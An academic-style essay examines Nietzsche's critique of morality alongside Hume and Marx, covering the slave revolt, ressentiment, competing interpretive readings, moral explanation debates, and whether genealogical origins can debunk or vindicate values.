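Nietzsche comes closest to Hume in section 301 of *The Gay Science* (1882). He says that nothing in nature has value in itself, and that whatever has value now has it because people once gave it value, as a present. He adds that thoughtful people imagine they are watching the play of life from the audience, when they are really writing it.

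Like Hume, Nietzsche thinks that a world without minds would contain no value, and that we overlook what we contribute. He lists colours among the things we have added to the world. He also uses the image of gilding, as Hume does. Hassan points to another section of *The Gay Science* in which Nietzsche says that the Greeks gilded their passions, while St Paul found the passions dirty.

Hume's taste works in much the same way in everybody, and nobody decides what to approve of. Nietzsche, by contrast, gives most of the creative work to a few people, "we who think and feel at the same time". The rest learn the parts these few have written. He later credited the poet-knights of Provence with inventing love as a passion, which generations of lovers then felt as if it were natural. Hume could answer that the poets only reshaped feelings people already had, and this may be true of most new values.

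Hume and Nietzsche also disagree about what happens when people find out that they are the source of values. Hume expected little change in practice. Nietzsche thought that people who learned this might be proud of having created their values, and might create different ones.

Nietzsche calls value a present. If I give you a coat, it is really yours, even though it was not yours last week. If people have given value to courage in the same way, then it is true that courage has value now, though it would be a mistake to think it had this value before anyone gave it. This is hard to reconcile with the view, which some of Nietzsche's interpreters attribute to him, that every judgement of value is false.

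### What morality costs

Nietzsche says in the preface to the *Genealogy* that he cared about the origin of morality mainly as a way to find out what morality is worth, though he did not think its origin alone could settle this. People had always assumed that a good man is worth more than an evil one, and he asks what would follow if the opposite were true. Perhaps goodness makes life safer and more comfortable now but keeps human beings from becoming as powerful and splendid as they could be. In that case, he says, morality would be "the danger of dangers". He was especially suspicious of compassion.

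Nietzsche cannot have been attacking all morality, because he also writes of "higher moralities" that he would welcome. Brian Leiter therefore calls Nietzsche's target "morality in the pejorative sense". According to Leiter's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004), a moral code fits this description if it makes false assumptions about human beings, or if its rules harm the highest people while benefiting the lowest, or both. Christian morality is the main example.

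The moral code may assume that people have free will, that we can know which motives they act from, and that they are alike enough for the same rules to suit all of them. Nietzsche rejects all three. He argues that to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be the cause of yourself, which he compares to pulling yourself out of a swamp by your own hair. He also thinks that we know only a few of the drives that move us and are often wrong about those.

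Nietzsche illustrates the third assumption with Luigi Cornaro, an Italian whose popular book recommended his own meagre diet as the way to a long life. Nietzsche says Cornaro confused cause and effect. Cornaro's unusually slow metabolism explained both why he lived so long and why he fell ill if he ate more. A scholar who burned up energy quickly would ruin his health on the same diet. Nietzsche thinks humility, similarly, might suit one person and cripple another.

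According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nietzsche objects to morality more for the harm it does than for its false assumptions, since he writes that he does not object to "error as error". For example, some forms of utilitarianism do not require free will, but he would still object to them if they held great people back.

A hypothetical young composer could write great music if she spent ten years mostly alone and paid little attention to other people's troubles. But she has learned that she ought to relieve suffering wherever she finds it, and that her projects matter no more than anyone else's. When a sick neighbour knocks, she feels too guilty not to answer. She also regards her own unhappiness as something to get rid of, whereas Nietzsche thought that great work often needs it. She becomes kind and fairly contented, but she does not write the great music she could have written.

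This may happen sometimes, but it is hard to tell how often, since composers who gave up writing because of morality left no music. Bach wrote much of his music for Lutheran services, and Beethoven, whom Nietzsche admired, set Schiller's line about all men becoming brothers. Nietzsche admits in the *Genealogy* that priests, for all the damage they did, first gave the human soul depth. So the morality he attacks may have helped produce some of the people he thinks it harms. And even if the composer would have written the symphony instead of helping her neighbour, Nietzsche still has to explain why the symphony matters more than the help.

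### The lambs and the birds of prey

The first essay of the *Genealogy* explains how Europeans came to admire kindness and humility. Nietzsche tells it as a story about warriors, priests and slaves:

1. Warriors who rule a society call themselves good, by which they mean noble, strong, truthful and happy. "Bad" is an afterthought, a word for ordinary people who are none of these things.
2. The priests also belong to the ruling class, but they quarrel with the warriors and are too weak to win. The people at the bottom cannot fight back either.
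3. A noble who suffers an insult hits back at once or forgets about it. The powerless can do neither, so their hostility builds up. Nietzsche calls this stored-up hostility *ressentiment*.
4. They take revenge in their imaginations. They decide that their enemy is evil, and then that they themselves are good, because they are unlike him.
5. They find new names for their weaknesses. Their inability to take revenge becomes forgiveness, their submission becomes obedience, and their having to wait becomes patience.
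6. Over two thousand years, this morality displaces that of the nobles so completely that people forget there was ever another.

Aesop's fox, who could not reach the grapes, decided that they were sour. Nietzsche's weak people decide that only wicked foxes eat grapes.

The nobles begin with an idea of what is good and the weak with an idea of what is evil, so they can forbid the same act and still disagree about what is wrong with it. A noble might well condemn the factory owner, since the nobles prided themselves on telling the truth, and Nietzsche says that a man strong enough to keep his promises will have a stick ready for liars. But the noble would despise the owner as a petty man who falsifies the wage book, and might not care what happened to the workers. The reader condemns him as wicked on the workers' behalf.

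Nietzsche uses a story about lambs and large birds of prey to explain what the weak must believe in order to blame the strong. The lambs, unsurprisingly, dislike the birds. They tell one another that the birds are evil, and that whoever is least like a bird of prey must be good. The birds reply that they have nothing against the lambs, and that nothing tastes better than a lamb. To blame the birds, the lambs have to believe that a bird of prey is free to be a lamb.

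Nietzsche thinks grammar encourages this belief. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash were something it did. We likewise imagine a neutral self behind a strong person's actions, which could have chosen to be weak. He says there is no such self, and that "the doing is everything". But the belief is useful to the weak because it lets them blame the strong for being strong and take credit for their own gentleness, as though they had chosen it.

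Nietzsche's comparison of the strong to birds of prey is unfair to the weak, because people can consider whether to spare their victims and birds cannot. A warlord, for example, may spare a village in return for a ransom. Nietzsche himself says that nobles are considerate and restrained with one another and become savage only among strangers. If they can hold back at home, it is reasonable to ask them to hold back abroad. Blaming a man for ignoring reasons that he was able to follow does not require believing in a neutral self behind his actions.

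Nietzsche quotes Thomas Aquinas and Tertullian as evidence that Christian love conceals hatred. Aquinas promised that the blessed in heaven would see the damned suffer and enjoy their own happiness more. Tertullian, an early Christian writer, told his readers to stay away from the Roman games because the Last Judgement would be a better show, and he looked forward to watching the governors who had persecuted Christians burn. These passages suggest that some Christians enjoyed the thought of revenge, but they do not show that the desire for revenge led those Christians to love their neighbours. People who hate their persecutors may love their neighbours for separate reasons.

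The other two essays are about how people judge themselves. Nietzsche connects guilt with debt, and the German words for the two are nearly the same. A creditor who was not repaid could take pleasure in hurting the debtor instead. When people had to live peacefully in societies, they turned this cruelty against themselves, and Christianity taught them that they owed God a debt they could never repay. The ascetic priest, who preaches self-denial, told people who suffered that they had only themselves to blame. This made them feel worse, but it gave their suffering a meaning, which they needed even more than relief.

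If Nietzsche is right, Hume was wrong to hope that giving up false religion would be enough to cure people of fasting and penance. People who no longer believed in God would still want a reason for their suffering, and would probably find another way to punish themselves.

### Error, pretence and expression

Nietzsche's readers disagree about his view of moral judgement much as Hume's do. Hassan thinks that Nietzsche was an error theorist, but only about morality as most people understand it. The best evidence is that Nietzsche groups moral belief with beliefs that turned out to be false. He compares it with astrology, whose believers think that the stars revolve around human fate, and with the old belief that the sun is masculine or feminine. He also says that "duty" would lose its grandeur for people who understood where moral judgements come from, as "sin" already had.

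Some scholars object that Nietzsche had no theory of what moral sentences mean. Hassan replies that Nietzsche did not need one. Most people would assume that someone who calls stealing wrong is stating a belief about stealing, and only a philosopher who denies this needs a special theory.

It is harder to explain why the error should stop at morality. If people project every value onto the world, then "courage is admirable" ought to be as false as "lying is wrong". Hassan answers with an idea that Olson applied to Hume, that ordinary people's moral talk contains an error but we could reform it. Ordinary people mistakenly take their values to be part of the world, but Nietzsche's free spirits, the rare people who can think for themselves, avoid this error because they know that they have created theirs.

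But then other people could avoid the error as easily. A nurse might read Nietzsche, agree that compassion has no value in itself, and go on valuing it as something she and others have made valuable. Nietzsche might doubt that she had the strength to do this, but that would be a criticism of her, not of compassion. If Hassan's reading is right, denying moral facts does little to undermine any particular moral value. To show that compassion is worse than courage, Nietzsche has to show that it does harm.

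Nadeem Hussain reads Nietzsche as holding that every judgement that something is valuable is false. On this reading, the free spirits value things in a kind of make-believe, regarding them as valuable in themselves while knowing that they are not. Philosophers call this fictionalism. Critics reply that Nietzsche prized honesty, but pretence need not be dishonest, since an actor who plays Hamlet deceives nobody.

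A better objection, which Hassan reports from several critics, is that Nietzsche speaks of making things valuable, not of pretending that they are. A child who names a doll really gives it a name, but pretending that the doll is hungry does not make it hungry. Nietzsche seems to have something more like naming in mind when he describes value as a present.

Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick think Nietzsche gave up error theory in *The Gay Science* and became a noncognitivist. They rely partly on a section where he says we should learn from artists how to make things beautiful when they are not. Artists half hide things, or show them through coloured glass, and so change how we feel about them. On this reading, to create a value is to bring about a new attitude, and a judgement of value expresses that attitude.

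Clark and Dudrick also point out how much Nietzsche sounds like Hume. Hassan replies that this proves little, because an error theorist can agree that we colour the world with our feelings and add that we then form false beliefs about the colours. A later passage also counts against Clark and Dudrick's reading. Six years after *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche was still writing that moral judgements "believe in realities that are unreal", whereas merely expressing an attitude involves no belief. Clark and Dudrick could answer that only the morality Nietzsche attacked still contained false beliefs, but that would bring them quite close to Hassan.

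Leiter offers a different argument for scepticism in the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*. Moral philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a single basic principle. Kantians and utilitarians still disagree about whether an act is right because of the reasons behind it or because of its consequences, and hardly anyone changes sides. Chemists around the world, by contrast, agree about a great deal. Leiter thinks the best explanation is that there are no moral facts to discover, and that each philosopher defends the principles that meet his own psychological needs.

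Replying to Leiter, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood points out that philosophers agree about most ordinary cases. Nearly all think we should normally keep promises and should not torture people. They may also believe their own theories less firmly than they seem to. A philosopher who gives one theory a 40 per cent chance of being true and two others 30 per cent each may spend a career defending the first, even though she thinks it is probably false.

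Leiter's argument is also doubtful as a reading of Nietzsche. Hassan notes that its clearest statement comes from a notebook Nietzsche did not publish. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche calls it childish to conclude that no morality is binding just because nations have different moralities. Leiter can reply that disagreement between nations is weaker evidence than disagreement between philosophers who have spent their lives on the subject. But the published passages he cites are mostly about philosophers who invent reasons for what they already feel. Hassan points out that this practice would count against philosophers just as much if they all agreed.

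### Ranking values without moral facts

Nietzsche constantly ranks values and people. He places courage above comfort and Napoleon above the people who brought him down, and he seems to be doing more than stating his own preferences.

Leiter accepts that Nietzsche can claim no special authority for his preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leiter argues that this helps to explain Nietzsche's style. Since Nietzsche cannot prove that greatness matters more than equality, he writes for the few readers who might come to feel that it does, and tries to free them from a morality that is bad for them. He can still appeal to facts, such as the possibility that compassion might prevent someone from writing great music. That is relevant to readers who already care about great music, but it gives those who care more about sick neighbours no reason to change their minds.

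Alex Silk, whose view Hassan finds promising, gives Nietzsche a stronger answer. Silk thinks that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of people who have learned to look at things from many perspectives and to examine why they feel as they do. On this view a person can be wrong about what is valuable. For example, someone who despises pity only because his father did has not yet examined his attitude in this way, so it does not help determine whether pity is valuable.

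On Silk's reading, Nietzsche resembles Hume in asking us to correct our feelings by considering other points of view, though he expects few people to manage this and doesn't require those who do to agree. But someone might examine her feelings for years, consider life from the standpoint of the strong as well as the weak, and still prefer compassion to greatness. If Silk is right, Nietzsche could not say that she was mistaken.

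Leiter's answer gives Nietzsche less authority, but it explains better why he ranks values as he does.

### Heredity and the history of the revolt

Leiter thinks Nietzsche's explanations depend on a "doctrine of types", Leiter's name for the view that each person has a fixed physical and psychological constitution, which explains both what they do and which moral ideas attract them. In the preface to the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche says his thoughts and values grew from him as inevitably as fruit from a tree.

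In *The Case for Nietzschean Moral Psychology* (2007), Joshua Knobe and Leiter argue that the evidence favours Nietzsche over Aristotle, who thought that a good upbringing forms a good character, and Kant, who thought that people can act on principles they consciously choose. Knobe and Leiter rely heavily on studies of twins and adopted children. Identical twins are much more alike in personality than other twins, and adopted children grow up to resemble their adoptive families surprisingly little. In such studies, researchers usually attribute between 40 and 50 per cent of the differences in personality to heredity, and very little to growing up in the same home.

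These figures suggest that parents have little power to mould their children, but they support Nietzsche only in part. Heredity leaves half or more of the differences unexplained, so the figures do not show that anyone's type is fixed. They also mostly concern traits such as sociability or aggression. Upbringing has much more influence on which religion people belong to, and Nietzsche thought that religion had taught Europeans their morality. His account depends on this, because he holds that people of every type, strong and weak, came to accept the same values within two thousand years, which heredity cannot explain.

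Some evidence also suggests that people's conscious moral views affect their conduct less than they think. In 1937 the American psychologist Stephen Corey secretly marked students' tests before letting the students mark their own. Those who disapproved most strongly of cheating cheated about as much as the rest. This result seems to favour Nietzsche and is awkward for Hume, who took it as obvious that moral judgements influence what people do. But later researchers found that attitudes predict behaviour better when people are asked about the particular act, so Corey's result does not show that moral opinions have no effect on conduct.

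Nietzsche asked historians of morality to stick to what they could document, but he documented little of the slave revolt himself. Much of his evidence is about the origins of words. Some of it is sound. The German *schlecht*, "bad", did once mean "plain" or "simple", and the classicist A. W. H. Adkins showed in *Merit and Responsibility* (1960) that the main Greek word for "good" in Homer applies above all to wellborn and successful warriors. Other suggestions were wrong, such as the idea that *gut*, "good", is related to the German word for God.

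His account of the revolt is weaker. He says that the Jews began it as revenge on their conquerors, and that Christians inherited it. Later antisemites used this language, although Nietzsche despised the antisemites of his own day. The early Christians were not mainly slaves. In about 112 the Roman governor Pliny reported that people of every rank had joined them, and the historian Wayne Meeks concluded in *The First Urban Christians* (1983) that a typical member of St Paul's churches was a free craftsman or small trader. Nietzsche could reply that priests led the revolt, and that by "slave" he meant a frame of mind. But this reply would make his story harder to test, because a frame of mind leaves fewer traces than a social class.

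People also praised those who protected the weak long before the revolt Nietzsche describes could have happened. The Babylonian king Hammurabi, who conquered most of Mesopotamia in the eighteenth century BC, boasted in his laws that he had kept the strong from harming the weak and had given justice to widows and orphans. Nietzsche might say that a king who protects widows is showing off his strength. If so, people can admire concern for the weak without secretly hating the strong, and the reader who sides with the workers may have learned to do so from kings as well as from slaves.

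## Whether explaining a moral belief discredits it

Even if Nietzsche was right about the slave revolt, and Europeans admire kindness because people long ago hated the strong, kindness may still be admirable. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin commits the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have that structure, even though dreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

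If chemists had only the dream to go on, they would have no reason to believe in the ring, though it might still exist. A belief's origin counts against it only if some further premise connects the two, and sometimes the believers supply that premise themselves. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Gutting. Some people think they must obey the Ten Commandments because God handed them to Moses on Mount Sinai. A historian who showed that priests had composed them would take away this reason to obey, though there would still be other reasons not to murder.

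The reader who condemns the factory owner makes no claim about where her disapproval came from. A critic who wants to discredit her disapproval by explaining its origin therefore needs another premise, and Hume, Marx and Nietzsche suggest different ones.

### Whether moral facts explain anything

The premise closest to Hume is that we don't need moral facts to explain why people make moral judgements. In *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman (1977) imagines that you turn a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set fire to it. You see at once that this is wrong. To explain why you think so, we have to suppose that there is a burning cat and that you have learned to object to cruelty, but we don't seem to have to suppose that burning the cat really is wrong.

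Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training could explain the thought equally well without a proton, the observation would not be evidence for protons.

Critics of morality have built an argument from redundancy on this contrast:

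1. Moral facts are not part of the best explanation of anything we observe, including our own moral judgements.
2. If facts of some kind are not part of the best explanation of anything we observe, we have no reason to believe in them.
3. So we have no reason to believe in moral facts.

Hume asked whether we can find the vice in a murder, while Harman asks whether we need the vice to explain an observer's reaction. In Harman's example, hoodlums burn a cat, and he also considers whether they might have done it *because* it was wrong. He thinks their belief that it was wrong would then explain what they did, whether or not it was true. Nobody can see the number 12 either, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, and Harman thinks they never use purely moral assumptions.

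The American philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people explain things by moral facts all the time. One of his examples, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) discusses, is Selim Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue the snowbound Donner Party in 1847 but did very little. A historian's explanation was that Woodworth was no good. We might similarly say that Hitler ordered mass murder because he was depraved. *Moral Explanations* gives another example, the claim that the injustice of slavery helped end it.

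Sturgeon also proposed testing whether a fact is relevant to a belief by asking whether you would still have held the belief if the fact had been otherwise (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). If what the hoodlums were doing had not been wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as giving the cat a bath, and you would not have thought it wrong. The wrongness therefore seems relevant.

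This test is too easy to pass. Someone who believes that cruel acts carry a curse can say that if the hoodlums' act had not been cursed, it would not have been cruel, and she would not have thought it cursed, but this is no evidence for curses. Sturgeon can answer that the physicist also has to assume much of physics before a trail counts as evidence of a proton. But the physicist can also explain how the proton produces the trail, by knocking electrons off atoms so that vapour condenses around them. It is much less clear what the act's wrongness adds to an explanation that already includes the flames and the howling.

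According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the kind of account that Harman wanted from believers in moral facts. Harman himself thought that moral facts exist but that we make them, a view not far from Hume's.

Someone who shares Hume's view can even accept Sturgeon's examples. Sinclair argues that noncognitivists can also say that injustice caused the Russian Revolution of 1917. He compares such statements with programme explanations. When we say that a vase broke because it was fragile, we mean that its material was arranged in one of the many ways that make a vase break when someone drops it, not that the fragility was a separate force acting on it. Similarly, saying that injustice caused a revolution implies that something like hunger or flogging was going on and that this brought the revolution about. Moral explanations of this kind can be good ones without giving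 the realist an advantage.

The second premise is also doubtful, and Harman himself thought it too strong. Facts about the average American never explain what a particular American does, but we can still find evidence for them because they depend on facts about particular Americans. Wrongness might depend in the same way on pain, deceit and people's responses to them. *Moral Explanation* (2021) suggests that a realist could instead deny that a principle must explain an observation to be confirmed by it. The realist could then test moral principles against particular cases, as scientists test theirs, and still admit that moral facts don't cause anything.

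The argument from redundancy is therefore a bigger problem for Clarke than for the reader. Clarke has not shown that we need the eternal unfitness he posits to explain what people think. If the reader means only that the owner's conduct has the power to arouse disapproval, the argument gives her no reason to stop saying so.

Nietzsche sometimes argues this way too, as when he says in *Twilight of the Idols* that morality deals in imaginary causes. But Prescott-Couch points out that any explanation without moral facts would serve this argument equally well, including the one by Nietzsche's former friend Paul Rée that Nietzsche attacks in the *Genealogy*. Rée traced morality to the praise people gave unselfish acts because they were useful. If the redundancy of moral facts were Nietzsche's main complaint, he would have had no reason to dispute Rée's history. The complaint would also count equally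 against the warriors, who presumably believed they really were better than everyone else.

### Beliefs that interest or resentment produced

Nietzsche's history seems better suited to an argument about unreliability, and so does Marx's account of ruling ideas:

1. People hold a certain moral belief because it suits a class, or because resentment made it attractive to them.
2. Interest or resentment would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
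3. Someone who learns this, and has no independent support for the belief, is no longer justified in holding it.
4. So people who learn where this belief came from should give it up unless they can find other support for it.

A belief can be true even if it has a bad cause. A man who hates his neighbour may decide that the neighbour stole his bicycle. He would have believed this whether or not it was true, so his certainty is no evidence of the theft. But the neighbour might still have stolen it, and if the police find the bicycle in the neighbour's shed, the man then has an excellent reason to believe what he first believed out of spite.

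Learning what caused a belief may only prompt us to reconsider it. Prescott-Couch uses the example of someone who realises that he values classical music only because everyone around him does. He ought to ask himself whether the music is any good. But he ought to do the same if a friend asked him why he was so sure, even though the friend's question is not evidence that the music is bad.

The reader can point to the owner's lie and how it harmed the workers. To discredit her judgement, Nietzsche would have to show that resentment also makes her treat these facts as reasons, which would mean questioning nearly everything she could say in her defence. He also has trouble calling resentment unreliable. As Prescott-Couch explains, an unreliable way of forming beliefs tends to miss the truth. If there are no moral truths, as Nietzsche seems to think, resentment is no more likely to miss them than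 any other source of moral belief. The argument from redundancy therefore undermines the argument from unreliability, although critics often use them together.

Both the slaves and their masters formed their moral beliefs in unreliable ways. The masters, who were warriors, called themselves good because they were pleased with themselves, which is not a reliable way to find out whether they were good.

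This kind of argument works best when the critic trusts some other moral beliefs. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that people may oppose abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in societies that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. He can treat this influence as a distortion because he trusts his own utilitarian principles more. Hume also has a standard, the general point of view, by which he can criticise a man who calls his enemy vicious out of hostility. So Hume can and does use the argument against particular judgements, while Nietzsche has more difficulty using it against morality as a whole.

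The claim that resentment produced the belief also has problems. Millgram (2007), in *Who Was Nietzsche's Genealogist?*, points out that Nietzsche dismisses an explanation like Rée's because it requires people to have forgotten why they first praised unselfishness, even though they saw every day that it was useful. But Nietzsche's own story requires even more forgetting. If the slaves made up hell to punish their masters, they could find it satisfying only after forgetting that they had made it up. The problem remains if the priests invented hell and the slaves merely believed in it, because Tertullian was a churchman and seems to have sincerely looked forward to watching the damned suffer.

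Leiter suggests that the invention was unconscious, so nobody had anything to forget. Millgram thinks Nietzsche planted such contradictions on purpose, to show how absent-minded scholars are. If Millgram is right, readers should be careful about using the story as evidence of what caused anyone's beliefs.

### Beliefs that do harm

Marx and Nietzsche both care at least as much about what moral beliefs do as about where they came from. Their complaints suggest a functional argument:

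1. A certain moral belief harms the people who hold it, or helps others to dominate them.
2. People have a reason to get rid of a belief that does this.
3. So they have a reason to get rid of it.

However, a harmful belief can still be true. A patient who learns that she is unlikely to recover may despair and do worse as a result, but her doctor was still right. She also can't stop believing it just because she would be better off. At most, she might avoid thinking about it. Likewise, a worker who learns that his belief in fair wages is convenient for the owner can answer that it may still be true.

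In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the American philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three kinds of fault an ideology can have, a distinction Buchanan and Levinson later restated in *Theories of Ideology*. An ideology has an epistemic fault if something is wrong with it as a set of beliefs, for instance because it presents one group's interest as everyone's. It has a functional fault if it does something bad, such as keeping an oppressive class in power. It has a genetic fault if people hold it from motives they could not bear to admit.

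Marx finds the first two faults in the belief that wages are fair. It helps the owners keep their position, and it hides unpaid work, which on his figures comes to six hours. The belief need not have the third fault, the genetic one, because the worker has no shameful motive for holding it. The genetic fault fits Nietzsche's slaves better, since they would not like to learn that their love of their neighbours was a form of revenge. If Hume thought that ordinary people mistake their disapproval for a quality of the act, he found only an epistemic fault.

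Geuss thought that critics of ideology could not rely on its functional faults alone. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes him as saying that they criticise an ideology for being "a form of delusion", not for being nasty or immoral. On this view, Marx has to show that the worker is mistaken about something, using either the disputed claim about unpaid hours or some other account of what the worker has overlooked.

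In *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, Epstein offers a way to loosen this requirement. He thinks many genealogical arguments do commit the genetic fallacy, and blames this on the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. He would criticise concepts instead. For example, the claim that a man received a fair day's wage may be true by the usual standard, but one could still object to a concept of fairness that obscures the question of ownership.

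The functional argument also needs a standard of harm. Marx can appeal to the misery of people who want to escape it, which many readers will accept. Fewer will accept Nietzsche's standard of greatness.

### Nietzsche's warning about origins

Nietzsche knew that a discreditable history does not settle what a morality is worth. In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, he complains about historians who criticise a people's foolish opinions about their morality and think they have criticised the morality itself. A morality "could even have grown out of an error", he writes, and this would not affect the problem of its value. He compares morality to a medicine, which may help a patient whose ideas about medicine are nonsense.

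Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that he went further and set out to attack the whole practice of discrediting values by their origins. They find his reasons partly in his notebooks, where he says that people who think a thing is worth little because its origin is immoral are already making a moral judgement. Their reading goes roughly as follows:

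1. Many people assume that whatever is truly valuable must have a pure origin, free from luck, animal urges and struggles for power.
2. Nietzsche thinks that no value has such an origin, because there is "blood and horror" at the bottom of all good things. Slavery, for example, helped to make Greek philosophy possible.
3. Anyone who keeps the assumption and studies the history honestly will have to conclude that nothing is valuable.
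4. Nietzsche rejects this conclusion and will not lie about the history, so he gives up the assumption.

Queloz and Cueni compare people who keep the assumption to someone who stops believing in God and concludes that everything is permitted, because he still believes that only God could forbid anything.

This reading explains Nietzsche's warnings very well, but it doesn't fit the tone of the *Genealogy* as well, since he plainly enjoys telling Christians that their love grew out of hatred. Queloz and Cueni reply that he also criticises particular values by asking whether they help people to live, and that he can do this only once impure origins no longer count against every value. They accept the surprising consequence that a reader who no longer expects values to be pure may learn and believe the whole story of the slave revolt and still value compassion.

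If Queloz and Cueni are right, Nietzsche's case against compassion rests on the functional argument, and it is not obvious why he needed the history. Prescott-Couch compares him to an employer who cares only about what candidates can do now and thinks their skills change greatly over time. She would waste her time looking up how they performed twenty years ago. Nietzsche likewise cares about what morality is doing to people now, and he insists that it has changed greatly.

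Prescott-Couch suggests some answers. We may find it easier to see what a morality does for people when we look at strangers in the past, just as we see the trouble in a friend's marriage more easily than in our own. History may also show that our values came from several sources and conflict, which would explain why someone can admire both humility and ambition and feel guilty whichever she chooses.

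Others give the *Genealogy* a more modest role. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2023), in *The Genealogy as a contribution to a natural history of morals*, argues that the book only describes what Nietzsche planned to criticise and does not contain his critique of morality. Yonover, in *Genealogy as Gateway Drug*, thinks the book can free readers from moral prejudices without justifying anything. Scholars still discuss how much such a history can achieve, as in James Pearson's *Nietzsche and the Limits of Genealogical Critique* (2026).

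### Origins that vindicate

An account of where a value came from can also make people more confident in it. *On possibilising genealogy* (Lorenzini 2020) contrasts such vindicatory genealogies with unmasking ones. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams imagined a small, simple society whose members depend on one another for information, such as whether a leopard is on the other side of the hill. Each of them needs the others to look carefully and report honestly. But each will sometimes gain by lying, so the arrangement will break down unless people come to value truthfulness for its own sake. Someone who learns this can go on valuing truthfulness, and now understands why people need to.

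Williams's model was Hume's account of justice as a human invention. He thought that a person could accept this account and respect justice as much as before, or more if she had feared that justice must either come from another world or be nothing.

Marx could tell almost the same story as Hume, in which people come to regard certain rules as just, and this belief helps to keep the rules in place. The story vindicates the rules if nearly everyone gains by them, and discredits them if one class gains at the expense of another. We have to look at who gains now, because rules that once suited everybody may have stopped doing so. Defending a rule just because it began well is the genetic fallacy in reverse.

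Williams's society is imaginary. Garruzzo (2025), in *History and the Will to Power*, objects that philosophers now use "genealogy" for any evaluation that appeals to origins, even openly hypothetical ones. Whether the origins are real affects what each writer can prove. Williams only wants to show that people like us would need truthfulness, and an imaginary society can show that. Nietzsche uses the slave revolt to explain why people admire kindness, which an imaginary revolt couldn't do, so he needs at least the main part of his story to be true.

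Nietzsche wrote a vindicatory genealogy himself. In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he says that justice began between parties of roughly equal power, who bargained because they saw that fighting would ruin them both. Queloz (2017), in *Nietzsche's Pragmatic Genealogy of Justice*, takes this as evidence that Nietzsche's method can support a value as well as subvert one. But this genealogy supports justice only among equals, just as Hume's account left out creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. Nietzsche cites the Greek historian Thucydides, who describes how Athenian envoys told the people of the small island of Melos that justice did not apply between the strong and the weak. When the Melians refused to submit, the Athenians besieged them, killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

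## Whether Hume is more radical than Marx and Nietzsche

A moral belief's origin alone does not discredit it, so anyone who thinks Hume the most radical of the three critics has to say what is radical about his explanation. Philosophers who compare him with Marx or Nietzsche have mostly asked how much they have in common. *Morality Critics* (Leiter 2009) does rank critics of morality, arguing that those from continental Europe generally make much deeper criticisms than English-speaking ones. But its main English-speaking examples are Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams, not Hume.

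One can still build a case for Hume from his own texts:

1. Hume's explanation applies to every moral judgement, whatever it condemns and whoever gains by it.
2. He traces these judgements to human nature, so no revolution or change of character would put an end to them.
3. His explanation therefore also applies to the values from which Marx and Nietzsche criticise morality, such as hatred of exploitation and admiration for strength.
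4. So Marx and Nietzsche criticise some values from the standpoint of others, while Hume's criticism reaches all of them.

### One explanation for everybody

Suppose the workers at a factory go on strike. One calls the owner a thief, the owner calls the strikers ungrateful, and a vicar calls both sides greedy. Marx would treat the owner's opinion differently from the worker's, because the owner's helps to keep the factory in his hands. Nietzsche might suspect the worker of resentment. Hume would explain all three opinions the same way. Each speaker has thought about somebody's conduct, felt disapproval, and talked as if the fault were in the conduct itself.

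But Hume can explain how everyone makes moral judgements without criticising those judgements, just as a physiologist can explain how everyone digests food without criticising what they eat. His explanation counts against all three speakers only if it shows that they are all mistaken, and on several readings of Hume it does not. If vice is a power to arouse disapproval, the vicar may be right. Hume would then be criticising far fewer judgements, mainly those of people who have not taken up the general point of view or who admire the monkish virtues. Millican's *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020) calls the question whether Hume was a projectivist "somewhat anachronistic", so it is risky to rest the claim that he is the most radical on the answer.

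Nietzsche's criticism can apply as widely as Hume's. His claim in *The Gay Science* that nothing in nature has value in itself covers whatever the owner, the striker and the vicar value.

The step about the critics' own values looks more damaging. If Marx's anger about unpaid work is a feeling that he projects onto the wage bargain, he is doing what the reader does when she condemns the false entry in the wage book. But Marx could accept this and keep his critique. Hume thought that facts about the world do not depend on our feelings, so a labourer who works six hours for nothing does so whatever anyone feels about it. Marx does need readers who care about those six hours, but on Hume's view every moral critic needs readers who care about something.

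Hume is a bigger problem for Marxists who give up Marx's factual claims. Leiter quotes G. A. Cohen, who had once defended Marx's theory of history, as saying that Marxism had lost much of its "hard shell of supposed fact" and that Marxists were therefore turning to moral and political philosophy. A Marxist who does this has to say what the injustice of capitalism consists in, and so faces a version of Hume's question about where to find the vice in a murder. Leiter thinks turning to moral philosophy is a mistake. In his view, Marx and Nietzsche are interesting because they meant their theories to be judged by the evidence.

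Nietzsche may have applied Hume's point to himself. On Leiter's reading, he claimed no special authority for his preference for greatness. Leiter calls this preference a matter of "evaluative taste" in an interview for the philosophy podcast Elucidations.

Hume's explanation of morality also applies to his own values. His dislike of monks and his fondness for cheerful company come from feeling, as everyone's values do. If this discredits Marx's anger, it also discredits Hume's list of virtues. Applying the explanation to a critic's own values therefore troubles only a critic who thinks they are an exception. If Geras was right that Marx condemned capitalism by a standard of justice he did not know he held, Marx may have been such a critic. But he could have accepted that his own values came from feeling without changing his mind about wages.

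### A fault that nobody can cure

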